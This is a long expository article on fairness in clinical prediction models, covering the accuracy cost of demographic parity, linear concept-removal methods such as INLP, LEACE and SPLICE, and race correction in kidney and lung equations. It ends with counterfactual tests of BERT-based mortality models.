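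Most debiasing methods reach parity only approximately, which lowers the bound by the remaining difference. If the model is allowed to flag older patients 10 percentage points more often, the bound falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The bound also weights both groups equally, regardless of their size. A group that makes up 4 percent of patients could have an error rate of 25 percent and add only one percentage point to the overall error rate.

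Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on census data, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31 percent for men and 11 percent for women. Without an adversary, the error rates for men and women added up to 0.275, and the model's predictions differed between the sexes by 18.9 points. A moderately strong adversary cut that difference to 3.2 points and raised the summed error only to 0.295. The strongest adversary cut the difference to 2.8 points but raised the summed error to 0.360, so removing the last 0.4 points added more than three times as much error as removing the first 15.7.

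### The cost for risk scores

Many hospital models give doctors a risk score instead of a flag. Suppose the older and younger groups are equally large, with death rates of 30 and 5 percent, and the model's only input is age group. The best scores are then 30 percent for every older patient and 5 percent for every younger one. Parity requires the same score for everyone, and the best choice is the average, 17.5 percent. Each score moves by 0.125, so the mean squared error rises by 0.125², or about 0.016, from 0.129 to 0.144.

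With real notes, risks also vary within each group. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) derives the most accurate score that satisfies parity. Each patient keeps their rank within their own group and gets the average of the two groups' scores at that rank. If the 80th percentile is a 50 percent risk among older patients and an 8 percent risk among younger ones, patients at that percentile in either group get 29 percent. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) expresses the resulting increase in error as a variance, which measures how far apart the groups' score distributions are. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) restates the minimum increase in error under exact parity as the unfairness of the best unconstrained predictor.

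Each group's AUROC stays the same because the ranks within the group do not change, but the scores become badly calibrated in both groups. The calculation also requires the patient's group, which is the information that removal is meant to erase.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound does not apply to equalized odds. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, trained a model against two adversaries, one for people who had the outcome and one for people who did not. If both adversaries fail completely, the groups look alike within each outcome, but the model can still flag one group more often than the other, by up to the difference in their base rates. The minimum error is then zero, but this only means that the criterion permits a perfect predictor, and accuracy still fell in their experiments. Their full method, which gives both outcomes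 equal weight in training, lost the least accuracy of any method on data about reoffending, where the outcomes were almost evenly split. It did worse on the census data, where about a quarter of people had the outcome, and deaths in hospital are rarer still.

Deleting a characteristic from a note is also different from enforcing parity. Suppose age affected survival only through heart function, kidney function and frailty, and the note recorded all three. Deleting "72-year-old" would not make predictions less accurate, but the model would still flag older patients more often, because more of them have failing hearts and kidneys. If a developer also removed those differences to enforce parity, the bound would apply in full, however detailed the note was.

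The theorem also does not distinguish just differences between groups from unjust ones. It defines error as disagreement with the recorded outcome, which can be wrong. Suppose 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women have heart disease, but doctors record it in only 12 percent of the women. A model that correctly identified every case would satisfy parity, but the evaluation would count its predictions for 8 percent of the women as errors. That is exactly the minimum error that the theorem requires, although here every counted error is a missed diagnosis that the model corrected.

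*What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, an ethics framework, argues that some differences in a clinical model's performance matter more ethically than others. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes choosing a fairness measure as a policy decision, because the trade-offs in intensive care differ from those in screening. Mathematical results can establish how much accuracy a model loses when parity is enforced, but not whether a hospital should accept that loss.

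### Why removal takes medical information with it

The bound would hold even for a method that removed only the characteristic, and real methods are less precise. INLP and adversarial training both rely on a probe, a classifier trained to predict the characteristic from the embedding. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can use information about the task even when it could predict the characteristic perfectly without that information. They proved this for the ideal case in which separate numbers in the embedding represent the task and the characteristic.

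In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers, one for severity of illness and one for age. Everyone with a severity of 1 dies and everyone with a severity of −1 survives, so a classifier that uses severity alone is always right.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Embedding (severity, age) | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, die | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |
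| Older, survive | 10% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| Younger, die | 10% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |
| Younger, survive | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |

The age number alone separates older from younger patients, and the nearest patients are 1 from the boundary. A probe that adds severity to age puts all four kinds of patient 1.41 from the boundary. Because the proof assumes that training favors the widest margin, the probe uses both numbers. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which is half severity. Older patients who die and younger patients who survive, 80 percent of the total, end up with identical embeddings, so no classifier can tell them apart. A new probe could predict age better than chance from the remaining 20 percent, so INLP would run a second round, which would leave every patient at (0, 0).

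Adversarial training can fail in a different way. Kumar and colleagues showed that the adversary may be exactly as accurate when a model mixes the characteristic into its embeddings as when it does not. If the mixing also widens the main task's margin, training will produce the mixed embeddings.

They then checked the theory on fine-tuned language models. Each test of INLP began with a classifier that did not use the characteristic being removed, so a good removal method should have changed nothing. In one task, the model judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the team removed information about negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation between negation and contradiction. On two sets of tweets, with gender and race as the characteristics, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Stopping early did not reliably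 help. On artificial data, by the time accuracy began to drop, the classifier depended more on the unwanted characteristic than it had at the start. The team kept the main classifier frozen in these tests, which is harsher than retraining it after each round. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce the models' reliance on gender or race in the tweets.

These results make clinical experiments harder to interpret. If a model predicts death less accurately after INLP has removed sex, sex may have been a useful risk factor, or INLP may have also removed information about severity that was correlated with sex.

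LEACE works directly from group averages instead of using a probe, but the correlation between age and severity still affects it, as the last column of the table shows. Older patients in the example are more severely ill on average, so LEACE has to change severity to make the two groups' averages equal. Among patients who die, the severity number falls to 0.4 for older patients and rises to 1.6 for younger ones. A classifier with its cut-off at zero would still be right about everyone, but as noise in the embeddings increased, it would start missing deaths among older patients long before it missed any among younger ones.

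*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict arises whenever the outcome and the characteristic are associated. Linear removal across the whole population must then either destroy the linear information about the outcome or leave the characteristic detectable among people with the same outcome. In the example, the numbers 0.4 and 1.6 still distinguish older from younger patients among those who die.

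Linear removal does not even guarantee parity. With a cut-off at zero, the classifier in the example would flag 80 percent of older patients and 20 percent of younger ones, just as it did before LEACE. LEACE equalizes only the groups' averages, and groups with equal averages can still have different shares of patients above the cut-off.

Nonlinear classifiers can recover still more. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) gave an example in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. If older patients are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and younger patients are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the groups, but a network that checks whether the two signs match identifies every older patient. The paper also proved that a linear model with several classes can reveal the group by predicting the quadrant. A model that predicts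 many diagnoses could reveal the group in a similar way. If it assigned one code whenever the first coordinate was positive and another whenever the second was, each code would be equally common in both groups, but only older patients would get both codes or neither.

### Removal that preserves task information

One way to protect information about the outcome is SPLICE, introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025). SPLICE erases the same direction as LEACE, which changes the embeddings as little as possible overall. SPLICE also minimizes the change, but it must keep the covariance between embedding and outcome, a measure of how the two vary together, exactly the same.

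In the example, LEACE lowers the average severity number of patients who die from 1 to 0.64, while SPLICE keeps it at 1. But SPLICE assigns 0.625 to older patients who die and 2.5 to younger ones, so the older patients' number is still a quarter of the younger patients', as it is under LEACE. SPLICE preserves the strength of the link between severity and death across all patients, but it does not undo the distortion between groups.

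Holstege and colleagues also proved that their method, SPLICE, leads to the same predictions as LEACE if a developer trains a new linear classifier on the edited embeddings without a penalty on large weights. Both methods erase the same direction, and the new classifier can compensate for any other difference between them. SPLICE can help when the developer keeps the old classifier or retrains it with such a penalty, as is common.

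One experiment compared SPLICE and LEACE in the case with a penalty, using online biographies to predict whether a person was a professor while removing gender. As the link between gender and profession in the training data grew stronger, SPLICE kept more accuracy than LEACE, both overall and in the group with the worst results. But the test data had no such link, so ignoring gender improved a model's accuracy. In a hospital, age and death are linked both in the training data and in the patients the model will serve.

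A test on Llama language models is closer to the clinical problem. It aimed to remove stereotypes, such as the association of "plumber" with men, while keeping the factual gender of words such as "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of the model continuing with "he" instead of "she" by 3.59. SPLICE reduced this factor to 0.79, where 1 means no influence. SPLICE also raised the factor for factual gender from 15.7 to 24.3, while LEACE lowered it to 12.1. In Llama 3 8B, both methods lowered the factor for factual gender from 19.0, SPLICE to 13.4 and LEACE to 7.7.

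This experiment was possible because every profession came with two scores, one for stereotype and one for fact. Hospital records contain no such scores to separate the effect of biology on a woman's recorded risk of heart disease from the effect of missed diagnoses. SPLICE would preserve the covariance with the recorded diagnosis, including whatever part comes from doctors overlooking the disease in women.

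TC-LEACE, a method from He and colleagues, instead equalizes the groups' averages separately among people with and without the outcome. In the example, older and younger patients with the same outcome differ only in the age number, so the method would leave severity unchanged. A model could still infer that a severely ill patient was probably older, but only because severity and age are linked. TC-LEACE corresponds more closely to equalized odds than to parity.

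The medical test of TC-LEACE used chest X-rays instead of notes. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost with LEACE, and it left about as much information about the tube as LEACE did among patients with the same diagnosis. It needs correct outcome labels, and its guarantee covers only linear classifiers.

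### Fairness penalties in clinical risk models

Kumar and colleagues suggested that developers might do better to constrain a model's predictions than its embeddings. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested that approach in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020). They used hospital records from 198,644 Stanford patients and 26,170 MIMIC-III patients, and insurance claims from about 8.1 million people. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. Most of the data were structured entries such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, though the Stanford data also included medical concepts extracted from notes.

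The team trained neural networks to minimize prediction error plus λ times a penalty for unfairness. The six penalties targeted parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity (equal true positive rates). For each of these criteria, one penalty compared the groups' average predictions and another compared the full distributions. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and characteristic, the team tried ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10.

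Penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity lowered performance in every group, with few exceptions, and stronger penalties lowered it further. Some parity penalties lowered performance similarly, some changed it little, and a few raised it. For readmission at Stanford, a parity penalty across racial and ethnic groups raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69.

This is almost the opposite of what one might expect from the lower bound, which applies to parity but not to equalized odds. Similar base rates are a likely explanation. Readmission rates at Stanford ranged only from 4.4 to 5.8 percent across racial and ethnic groups, so the minimum combined error under parity was just 0.014 for the two groups with the most different rates. Equalized odds, in the strict form that these penalties targeted, requires the model to separate patients with and without the outcome equally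 well in every group. Before any penalty, the AUROC for readmission ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across groups. A model that cannot improve for the groups with low AUROC can meet this requirement only by performing worse for the others.

The models without penalties were well calibrated in each group. Penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity generally worsened calibration, while parity penalties often had little effect on it. With either kind of penalty, the same score could correspond to different actual risks in different groups. Where this effect was large, it mainly affected a few groups.

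Pfohl and colleagues also measured ranking across groups, or how often a patient from one group who had the outcome scored above a patient from another group who did not. This mostly declined as λ rose. In some cases the groups' results converged, with one group's improving while others' worsened. Sometimes a penalty increased the violation it was supposed to reduce. For example, the strongest equal-opportunity penalty for sex raised that violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

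The experiment confirms that fairness constraints can worsen a model's performance on real clinical data, but it does not show that they must. Pfohl and colleagues noted that adding a penalty may exaggerate the trade-off compared with imposing the criterion as a strict constraint. They also objected to treating protected characteristics as interchangeable, as the penalties did. In their view, differences in outcome by race should be attributed mainly to structural racism, whereas differences by sex might also reflect physiology.

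## Age, sex and race as risk factors: the medical evidence

Whether a model should keep a difference between groups depends partly on why the difference exists. Men's higher recorded rate of heart disease, for example, could have a biological cause, such as hormones that protect some women. It could also come from social exposure, if more men smoked or worked in dusty air; from unequal care, if men had less preventive treatment; or from unequal recording, if doctors overlooked the disease in women. A model trained on these records would learn the same gap whatever the cause.

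Biology, exposure and poor care all affect how many people fall ill, so a model that ignored them would misjudge real risks. But a model should not reproduce differences that exist only because illness is recorded unequally. Most differences between groups have several causes, and researchers understand how these causes combine much better for age and sex than for race.

### Age and sex

An adult's risk of dying within a year roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so it is more than ten times as high at 72 as at 40. Older hearts, kidneys and immune systems recover less well from illness, so a model that predicts death in hospital should use age. It is less clear how much weight age should get, since it matters less when the notes record frailty well. Doctors may also treat older patients less aggressively, so some of the recorded deaths may reflect treatment decisions. A hospital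 that used the predictions to ration intensive care would then repeat those decisions.

About half of all women have a urinary tract infection at some point in their lives, several times the share of men, mainly because a woman's urethra is shorter and bacteria reach the bladder more easily. A model should therefore predict a higher chance of infection for a 30-year-old woman than for a 30-year-old man with the same fever and pain. The gap narrows in old age, when enlarged prostates make infections more common in men, so a fixed adjustment for sex would be wrong for many hospital patients. Predictions can also be wrong when a transgender patient's anatomy differs from what the model has learned to associate with their recorded sex.

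### The case against race correction

A calculator for children under two estimates the chance of a urinary infection, to help doctors decide whether to test a child's urine. It gives higher estimates for girls and uncircumcised boys, whose anatomy makes infection more likely. It also put the risk for children who were not Black at about 2.5 times the risk for Black children, a difference that anatomy does not explain.

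*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists medical tools that "correct" their results for race. One is the American Heart Association's heart failure score, which adds three points for any patient who is not Black. More points mean a higher predicted risk of dying in hospital, so a Black patient seems less urgent than other patients with the same test results. The association gave no reason for the adjustment. A heart surgery calculator instead raises the estimated risk for Black patients. For a low-risk White patient having a coronary bypass, it puts the risk of death at 0.492 percent, and changing only the race to Black raises it to 0.586 percent.

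Both adjustments could harm Black patients. A lower heart failure risk score may mean less specialist care, while a higher surgical risk score may lead a surgeon to advise against the operation. Whether a high-risk rating helps or hurts a patient depends on what the hospital does with it.

Vyas and colleagues agree that the developers used a defensible statistical method, testing which patient characteristics correlated with the outcome and keeping those that did. But they object that a correlation with race does not justify a correction until someone knows what race stands for in it. Genetic differences might justify one, but there is more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. In their view, racial differences in large datasets more often reflect the effects of racism, such as chronic stress. A doctor who sees race in a formula may then mistake the effects of injustice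 for a fixed trait and offer the patient less care. They would ask whether the evidence for a correction is robust, whether a plausible cause explains the racial difference, and whether using the correction would reduce inequity.

Most of the harms in the article are predictions about what doctors might do with a score. The kidney stone score, which added three points out of 13 for patients who were not Black, was also tested directly in a new group of patients, and race did not predict stones. The argument about causes also leaves a problem for outcome prediction, because if racism has damaged a patient's health, the patient's risk is higher whether or not the model includes race.

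### The kidney equation

Kidney function is the best-documented case. Laboratories use creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Because researchers had found higher average creatinine in Black people than in White people, a widely used equation from 2009 multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159. Some researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, but later analyses put that explanation in doubt. Under the equation, the same blood result that gave an estimate of 18 for other patients gave 20.9 for a Black patient of the same age and sex, which suggested healthier kidneys.

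In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. After ten months, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation without race. This 2021 equation still uses age and sex. Its developers re-estimated the other coefficients because, as *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains, deleting only the race term would have underestimated Black adults' kidney function by more than the new equation does.

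The two approaches have different effects on who gets a diagnosis. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that deletion alone would have raised the share of Black adults with a kidney function value below 60, the threshold for moderate kidney disease, from 5.8 to 10.4 percent, with no change for anyone else. In a different survey sample, *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* found that the 2021 equation raised the share among Black adults from 7.1 to 9.9 percent and lowered it among other adults from 7.5 to 5.9 percent. More than five million adults moved to a different disease stage. Developers of language models face a similar choice between deleting "Black" from the notes given to a finished model and retraining the model on notes without the word.

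Researchers dispute whether the new stages are more accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) contrasts two studies that compared estimates with direct measurements. In one, the equation refitted without race placed patients in the correct stage about as often as before, though modest bias remained. In the other, leaving out race made the estimates more biased and less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for other influences on creatinine. The 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in everyone else.

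A count of reclassified patients cannot show who benefits, because the same change can help one patient and harm another. A Black patient whose estimate drops below 60 may get earlier treatment for real disease or a wrong diagnosis, while a White patient whose estimate rises above 60 may avoid a wrong diagnosis or lose needed treatment.

Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, studied whether care changed after Stanford Health Care switched equations in December 2021. They followed 547,194 adults and compared later rates of referrals and visits to kidney specialists with the rates expected from the earlier trend. Black patients' estimates fell by 10 percent on average, and 18 percent of their measurements moved to a more severe stage. But their referral rate was 34 per 10,000 patients per quarter, against an expected 38, and their rate of specialist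 visits was 188, against an expected 189.

This could mean that the equation matters little to referrals, since doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure. Most of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, where a referral is less likely. But only 5 percent of the patients were Black, and the results were compatible with anything from a 43 percent fall in their referrals to a 23 percent rise. The typical wait for an appointment after referral also grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023. The team adjusted for this, but a before-and-after study cannot rule out every other change that happened at the same time.

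### Unequal care: the transplant waiting list

The old equation affected kidney transplants more directly. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. The Black patient in the example had an estimate of 20.9 and did not qualify, while anyone else with the same blood sample would have had an estimate of 18 and qualified. In January 2023 the national transplant network began to correct this. According to slides from SRTR, the US registry of transplant recipients, hospitals must find Black candidates whom the old equation had kept above 20 and backdate their waiting time. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reported that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received a correction over the following year.

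The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 21,000 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting-time credit, based on a study of all US kidney transplants between January 2022 and June 2025. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. The policy is a likely cause because only the group it affected saw an increase. Whether the patients will live longer is still unknown, and hospitals differ in how consistently they apply the corrections, as Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* notes.

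Suppose a developer had used records from before 2023 to train a model that predicts who will receive a kidney within three years. The model would have correctly predicted lower chances for Black candidates than for others with equally poor kidney function. That forecast would be useful to a hospital planning its operating rooms, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to refer would have added to the delay. Removing race from the model would make the forecast less accurate without getting anyone a kidney sooner. Backdating waiting times changed the outcome itself, which also made the old model wrong because it had learned a pattern caused by a rule that no longer applied.

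### Social exposure: the lung function equations

Lung tests measure how much air a person can blow out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the volume they expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and until recently US laboratories often included race. Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 liters for a White man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height. If both blow out 2.8 liters, the White man reaches 70 percent of his expected volume and the Black man 80 percent, so the same result looks healthier for the Black man.

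This is a mistake if average volumes differ because of polluted air, dangerous work or poverty, since the lower expectation then treats damage as normal. The lower expectation is correct if the cause is body build. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, cite an estimate that social conditions account for 26.3 percent of the gap between Black and White American adults and 6.6 percent of the gap between Asian and White adults. The remainder is not necessarily biological, because a survey can adjust only for the exposures it recorded, and many exposures act in childhood.

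In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral equation, GLI-Global, that gives everyone of the same age, sex and height the same expected volume. Its developers averaged four racial groups, giving each equal weight. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that for Black adults, this average moves the expected volume 62 percent of the way from the old Black value to the old White one, which in the example gives 3.81 liters. Although the equation leaves out race, using it still means assuming that social conditions caused 62 percent of the gap, more than twice the measured estimate. That figure follows from the equal weights, and no one chose it for medical reasons.

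The evidence for removing race from lung function equations comes mostly from cohort studies, which follow groups of people and record who falls ill or dies. In these studies, a given lung volume carries about the same risk of death whatever a person's race, and adjusting for race does not improve the prediction of later illness, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025). Cohort studies can establish this association, but they cannot show what made the lungs smaller or whether a new diagnosis helps the patient.

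Predictive accuracy can also be a poor guide to which equation is right. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested how well each version of the score ranked patients by risk of dying within ten years. The AUROC was 0.604 with the race-specific equation and 0.640 with the race-neutral one. A clearly wrong equation that assigned everyone the same expected lung volume, regardless of age, sex or height, reached 0.787. This is probably because older people have smaller lung volumes and die sooner, so the crude score partly measures age. A model that predicts death should use age, but a lung test is supposed to separate disease from normal aging.

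Removing race from the lung equations made their scores differ between racial groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that the race-specific equation produced scores unrelated to race, because it compared each patient with healthy people of the same race. In effect, it met demographic parity. With the race-neutral equation, a given score indicates about the same risk for everyone, which is close to calibration. The society chose the race-neutral equation for clinical care. A debiasing method that aims for parity would hide the group differences again.

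*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that, in one set of test results, the race-neutral equation raised the assigned severity of disease for 22.8 percent of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3 percent of White patients. A 2026 analysis of a hospital that serves many poor patients, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, also found that the equation gave fewer normal results among Black patients and more among White and Hispanic patients.

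A diagnosis of weaker lungs can lead to treatment or disability pay, but also to the loss of a job. Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated both effects for the United States. Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, reported that the new equation would raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by $1.1 billion and cut payments to White veterans by $524 million. It would also disqualify 754,000 more Black people from firefighting. Regulators were already concerned about jobs in 1978, when US safety rules for cotton workers required a race adjustment so that employers would not turn away healthy Black applicants. The 2024 estimates assume that everyone applies the equation mechanically, and do not measure what doctors and employers have actually done.

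### Unequal recording: family history of cancer

Including race can also help when a model's other information is less reliable for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southern United States (69 percent of them Black) would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease normally raises a person's risk. Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9 against 8.4 percent) and more often did not know whether they had one, although their cancer rate was slightly higher.

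A recorded family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants but by 0.98 among Black participants, for whom it had no predictive value. This is probably because many Black participants recorded as having no family history did have one. Their relatives may never have been diagnosed, or the participants may not have been told. The absence of a recorded family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a White one.

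Without race, the model had to use one factor for family history, 1.26, for everyone, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the effect of family history differ between the groups, the factor was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The new model also gave Black participants without a recorded family history 1.38 times the odds of White participants without one. The difference probably reflects unequal screening and access to care as well as missing family histories.

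Adding race to the model barely changed the AUROC, which rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and stayed at about 0.61 among White ones. Calibration improved more clearly. The model without race had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White ones, and adding race reduced both errors. Black participants made up 66.1 percent of the higher-risk half when the model left out race and 74.4 percent when it included race. If doctors used the model to decide whom to screen, removing race would lead them to screen fewer Black patients, which is the harm that critics of race correction want to prevent.

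This was a cohort study, so it measured associations and did not screen participants. The pattern held when Zink and colleagues added education, income and insurance to the model and when they defined family history in other ways. That makes poor recording a plausible cause but does not prove it. They also warn that including race may not help when the recorded outcome is biased. The study supplemented participants' reports with cancer registries and death records, whereas the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III depend on one hospital's doctors and billing staff.

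Better records would be a more complete solution, but a model has to work with the records it gets, including measurements that are less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026). A model that treats a reading of 94 percent the same way in both groups will underestimate the danger for some Black patients. Tests designed for general language models would usually reward that treatment. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 counted any difference between groups as a fault.

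### Keeping race or replacing it

Medical societies have mostly stopped using race in clinical calculators. By May 2026, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, they had removed it from the standard US tools for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a cesarean. The societies responsible for chest surgery and bone fracture calculators kept it because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much, which they considered unfair to underserved patients.

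People who favor keeping race argue that a prediction is meant to guide a decision about an individual patient. If Black patients are at higher risk than the rest of their record suggests, leaving out race means they get too little screening or treatment. The same reasoning applies to other groups. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes how the American Diabetes Association recommends screening Asian Americans for diabetes at a lower body mass index, which includes people whom a single threshold would miss. Many patients seem to agree. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries that Adibi and Sadatsafavi helped conduct, 75.3 percent were comfortable with a medical calculator using race or ethnicity, rising to 87.9 percent if their doctor explained the reason.

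One reply is that a model can accurately predict the wrong outcome. Vyas and colleagues describe a widely used tool that estimated patients' health needs from their past medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the tool underestimated how ill they were, however well it predicted spending. Racial categories are also crude. The kidney equation did not specify how to classify a patient with a Black father and a White mother, and in the survey, between 22.1 and 42.9 percent of respondents, depending on the tool, did not see themselves in the categories offered.

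Including race sometimes does not improve a model's predictions. *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that after researchers rebuilt the calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean without race, it had excellent calibration and about the same AUROC as before. The old version predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, which may have discouraged doctors from offering them a vaginal birth.

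Instead of keeping race as a variable, researchers can measure whatever it stands for. Cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gives estimates of kidney function whose accuracy does not vary with race. For donated kidneys, some researchers have proposed replacing the donor's race with a test for variants of the APOL1 gene. Direct measures can also correct errors within a racial group. *Performance of estimated glomerular filtration rate equations across ethnic groups* found that creatinine overestimated kidney function overall in a British cohort from 2026. Low muscle mass in patients with cancer or blood disorders may have contributed, and a race term would not correct for that.

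These replacements also have limits. Cystatin C tests are relatively expensive and not available everywhere, and better measurement does not guarantee equal access. Researchers quoted in UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) found that an equation combining creatinine and cystatin C still left a racial gap in waiting time before dialysis, while the race-free creatinine equation did not. In the colorectal cancer study, race remained informative after income, education and insurance were added. Patients do not necessarily prefer a social proxy either. Only 47.1 percent of the survey's respondents were comfortable with a calculator that used their postal code.

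The best way to handle race in a medical equation may also differ between countries. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) reports that, among 21,617 people from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam, the 2021 kidney equation, which omits race, hardly changed who was classified as having kidney disease. International kidney guidelines from 2024 encourage each region to use the validated equation that best fits its population, according to *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation*.

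In all these formulas, race was a single number that a committee could inspect, refit or delete. A language model has no such number, so researchers have to change the text to find out whether, and by how much, the word "Black", an interpreter's name or a note about sickle cell disease shifts its prediction.

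## Tests that change one characteristic in a patient's note

A counterfactual test measures how strongly a model's prediction depends on one characteristic of a patient. The tester changes that characteristic in the note, leaves the rest alone and runs the model on both versions. Suppose "72-year-old woman" becomes "72-year-old man" in the invented admission note, and the predicted risk of death rises from 18 to 20 percent. If the model always gives the same output for the same text, the edit must have caused the rise. Comparing real men and women could not show this, because they also differ in their illnesses and treatment.

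### How the test works

Van Aken and colleagues brought the test to outcome prediction in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, adapting an approach that other researchers had used on general language software. It has four steps:

1. Choose the groups to compare, such as female, male and transgender patients.
2. Make one copy of the whole test set for each group, and edit every note so that it describes a patient from that group. Notes that already do so stay as they are.
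3. Run the model on every copy and average its predicted probabilities for each outcome.
4. Compare each group's average with the averages of the other groups.

For the last step, the deviation of group *i* is

*c*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − (1/*N*) Σ *p*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢ is the group's average probability and the sum runs over the *N* other groups. One model, CORe, gave an average risk of death of 0.239 when every note described a woman, 0.245 when every note described a man and 0.229 when every note described a transgender patient. The deviation for transgender patients is 0.229 − (0.239 + 0.245)/2 = −0.013, or 1.3 percentage points below the others.

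MIMIC-III notes usually describe the patient in their opening words, so a program could make the edits. It replaced or added the mention of the characteristic, using phrases from the training notes, and for gender it also changed every pronoun. The age test alone required more than 700,000 predictions, because it covered 9,829 test notes, each with every age from 18 to 89 and a label for patients over 90.

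The test does not use the patients' outcomes. Van Aken and colleagues argued that a record shows only one of the courses a patient's illness could have taken and may contain the biases the test is meant to detect. Leaving outcomes out also let them study groups too rare for an ordinary evaluation. But without outcomes, the test can show only that a prediction changed, and someone still has to judge whether it should have.

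### Similar scores, different patterns

The three models were BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT, which was trained from scratch on biomedical articles. All three share the BERT design and were fine-tuned on the same notes with the same settings. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.826, 0.840 and 0.843 for predicting death and 0.828, 0.835 and 0.838 for predicting diagnoses.

The three models nevertheless treated age very differently when predicting death. CORe's predicted risk rose with age and followed the training data closely, including its random peaks and dips. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90. BioBERT's did not change with age until the "over 90" label appeared, so the invented patient would have had about the same predicted risk at 40 as at 72. The models agreed more on diagnoses, and all three predicted acute kidney failure more often in older patients and drug abuse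 more often in younger ones. They also predicted a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders at 73 than at 74, probably because a BERT-type model learns each number separately, without the information that the two ages are adjacent.

The average predicted risks of death for the other two characteristics were:

| Every note describes the patient as | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.335 |
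| Male | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| Transgender | 0.117 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.333 |
| White | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.329 |
| African American | 0.116 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| Hispanic | 0.118 | 0.237 | 0.331 |
| Asian | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.330 |

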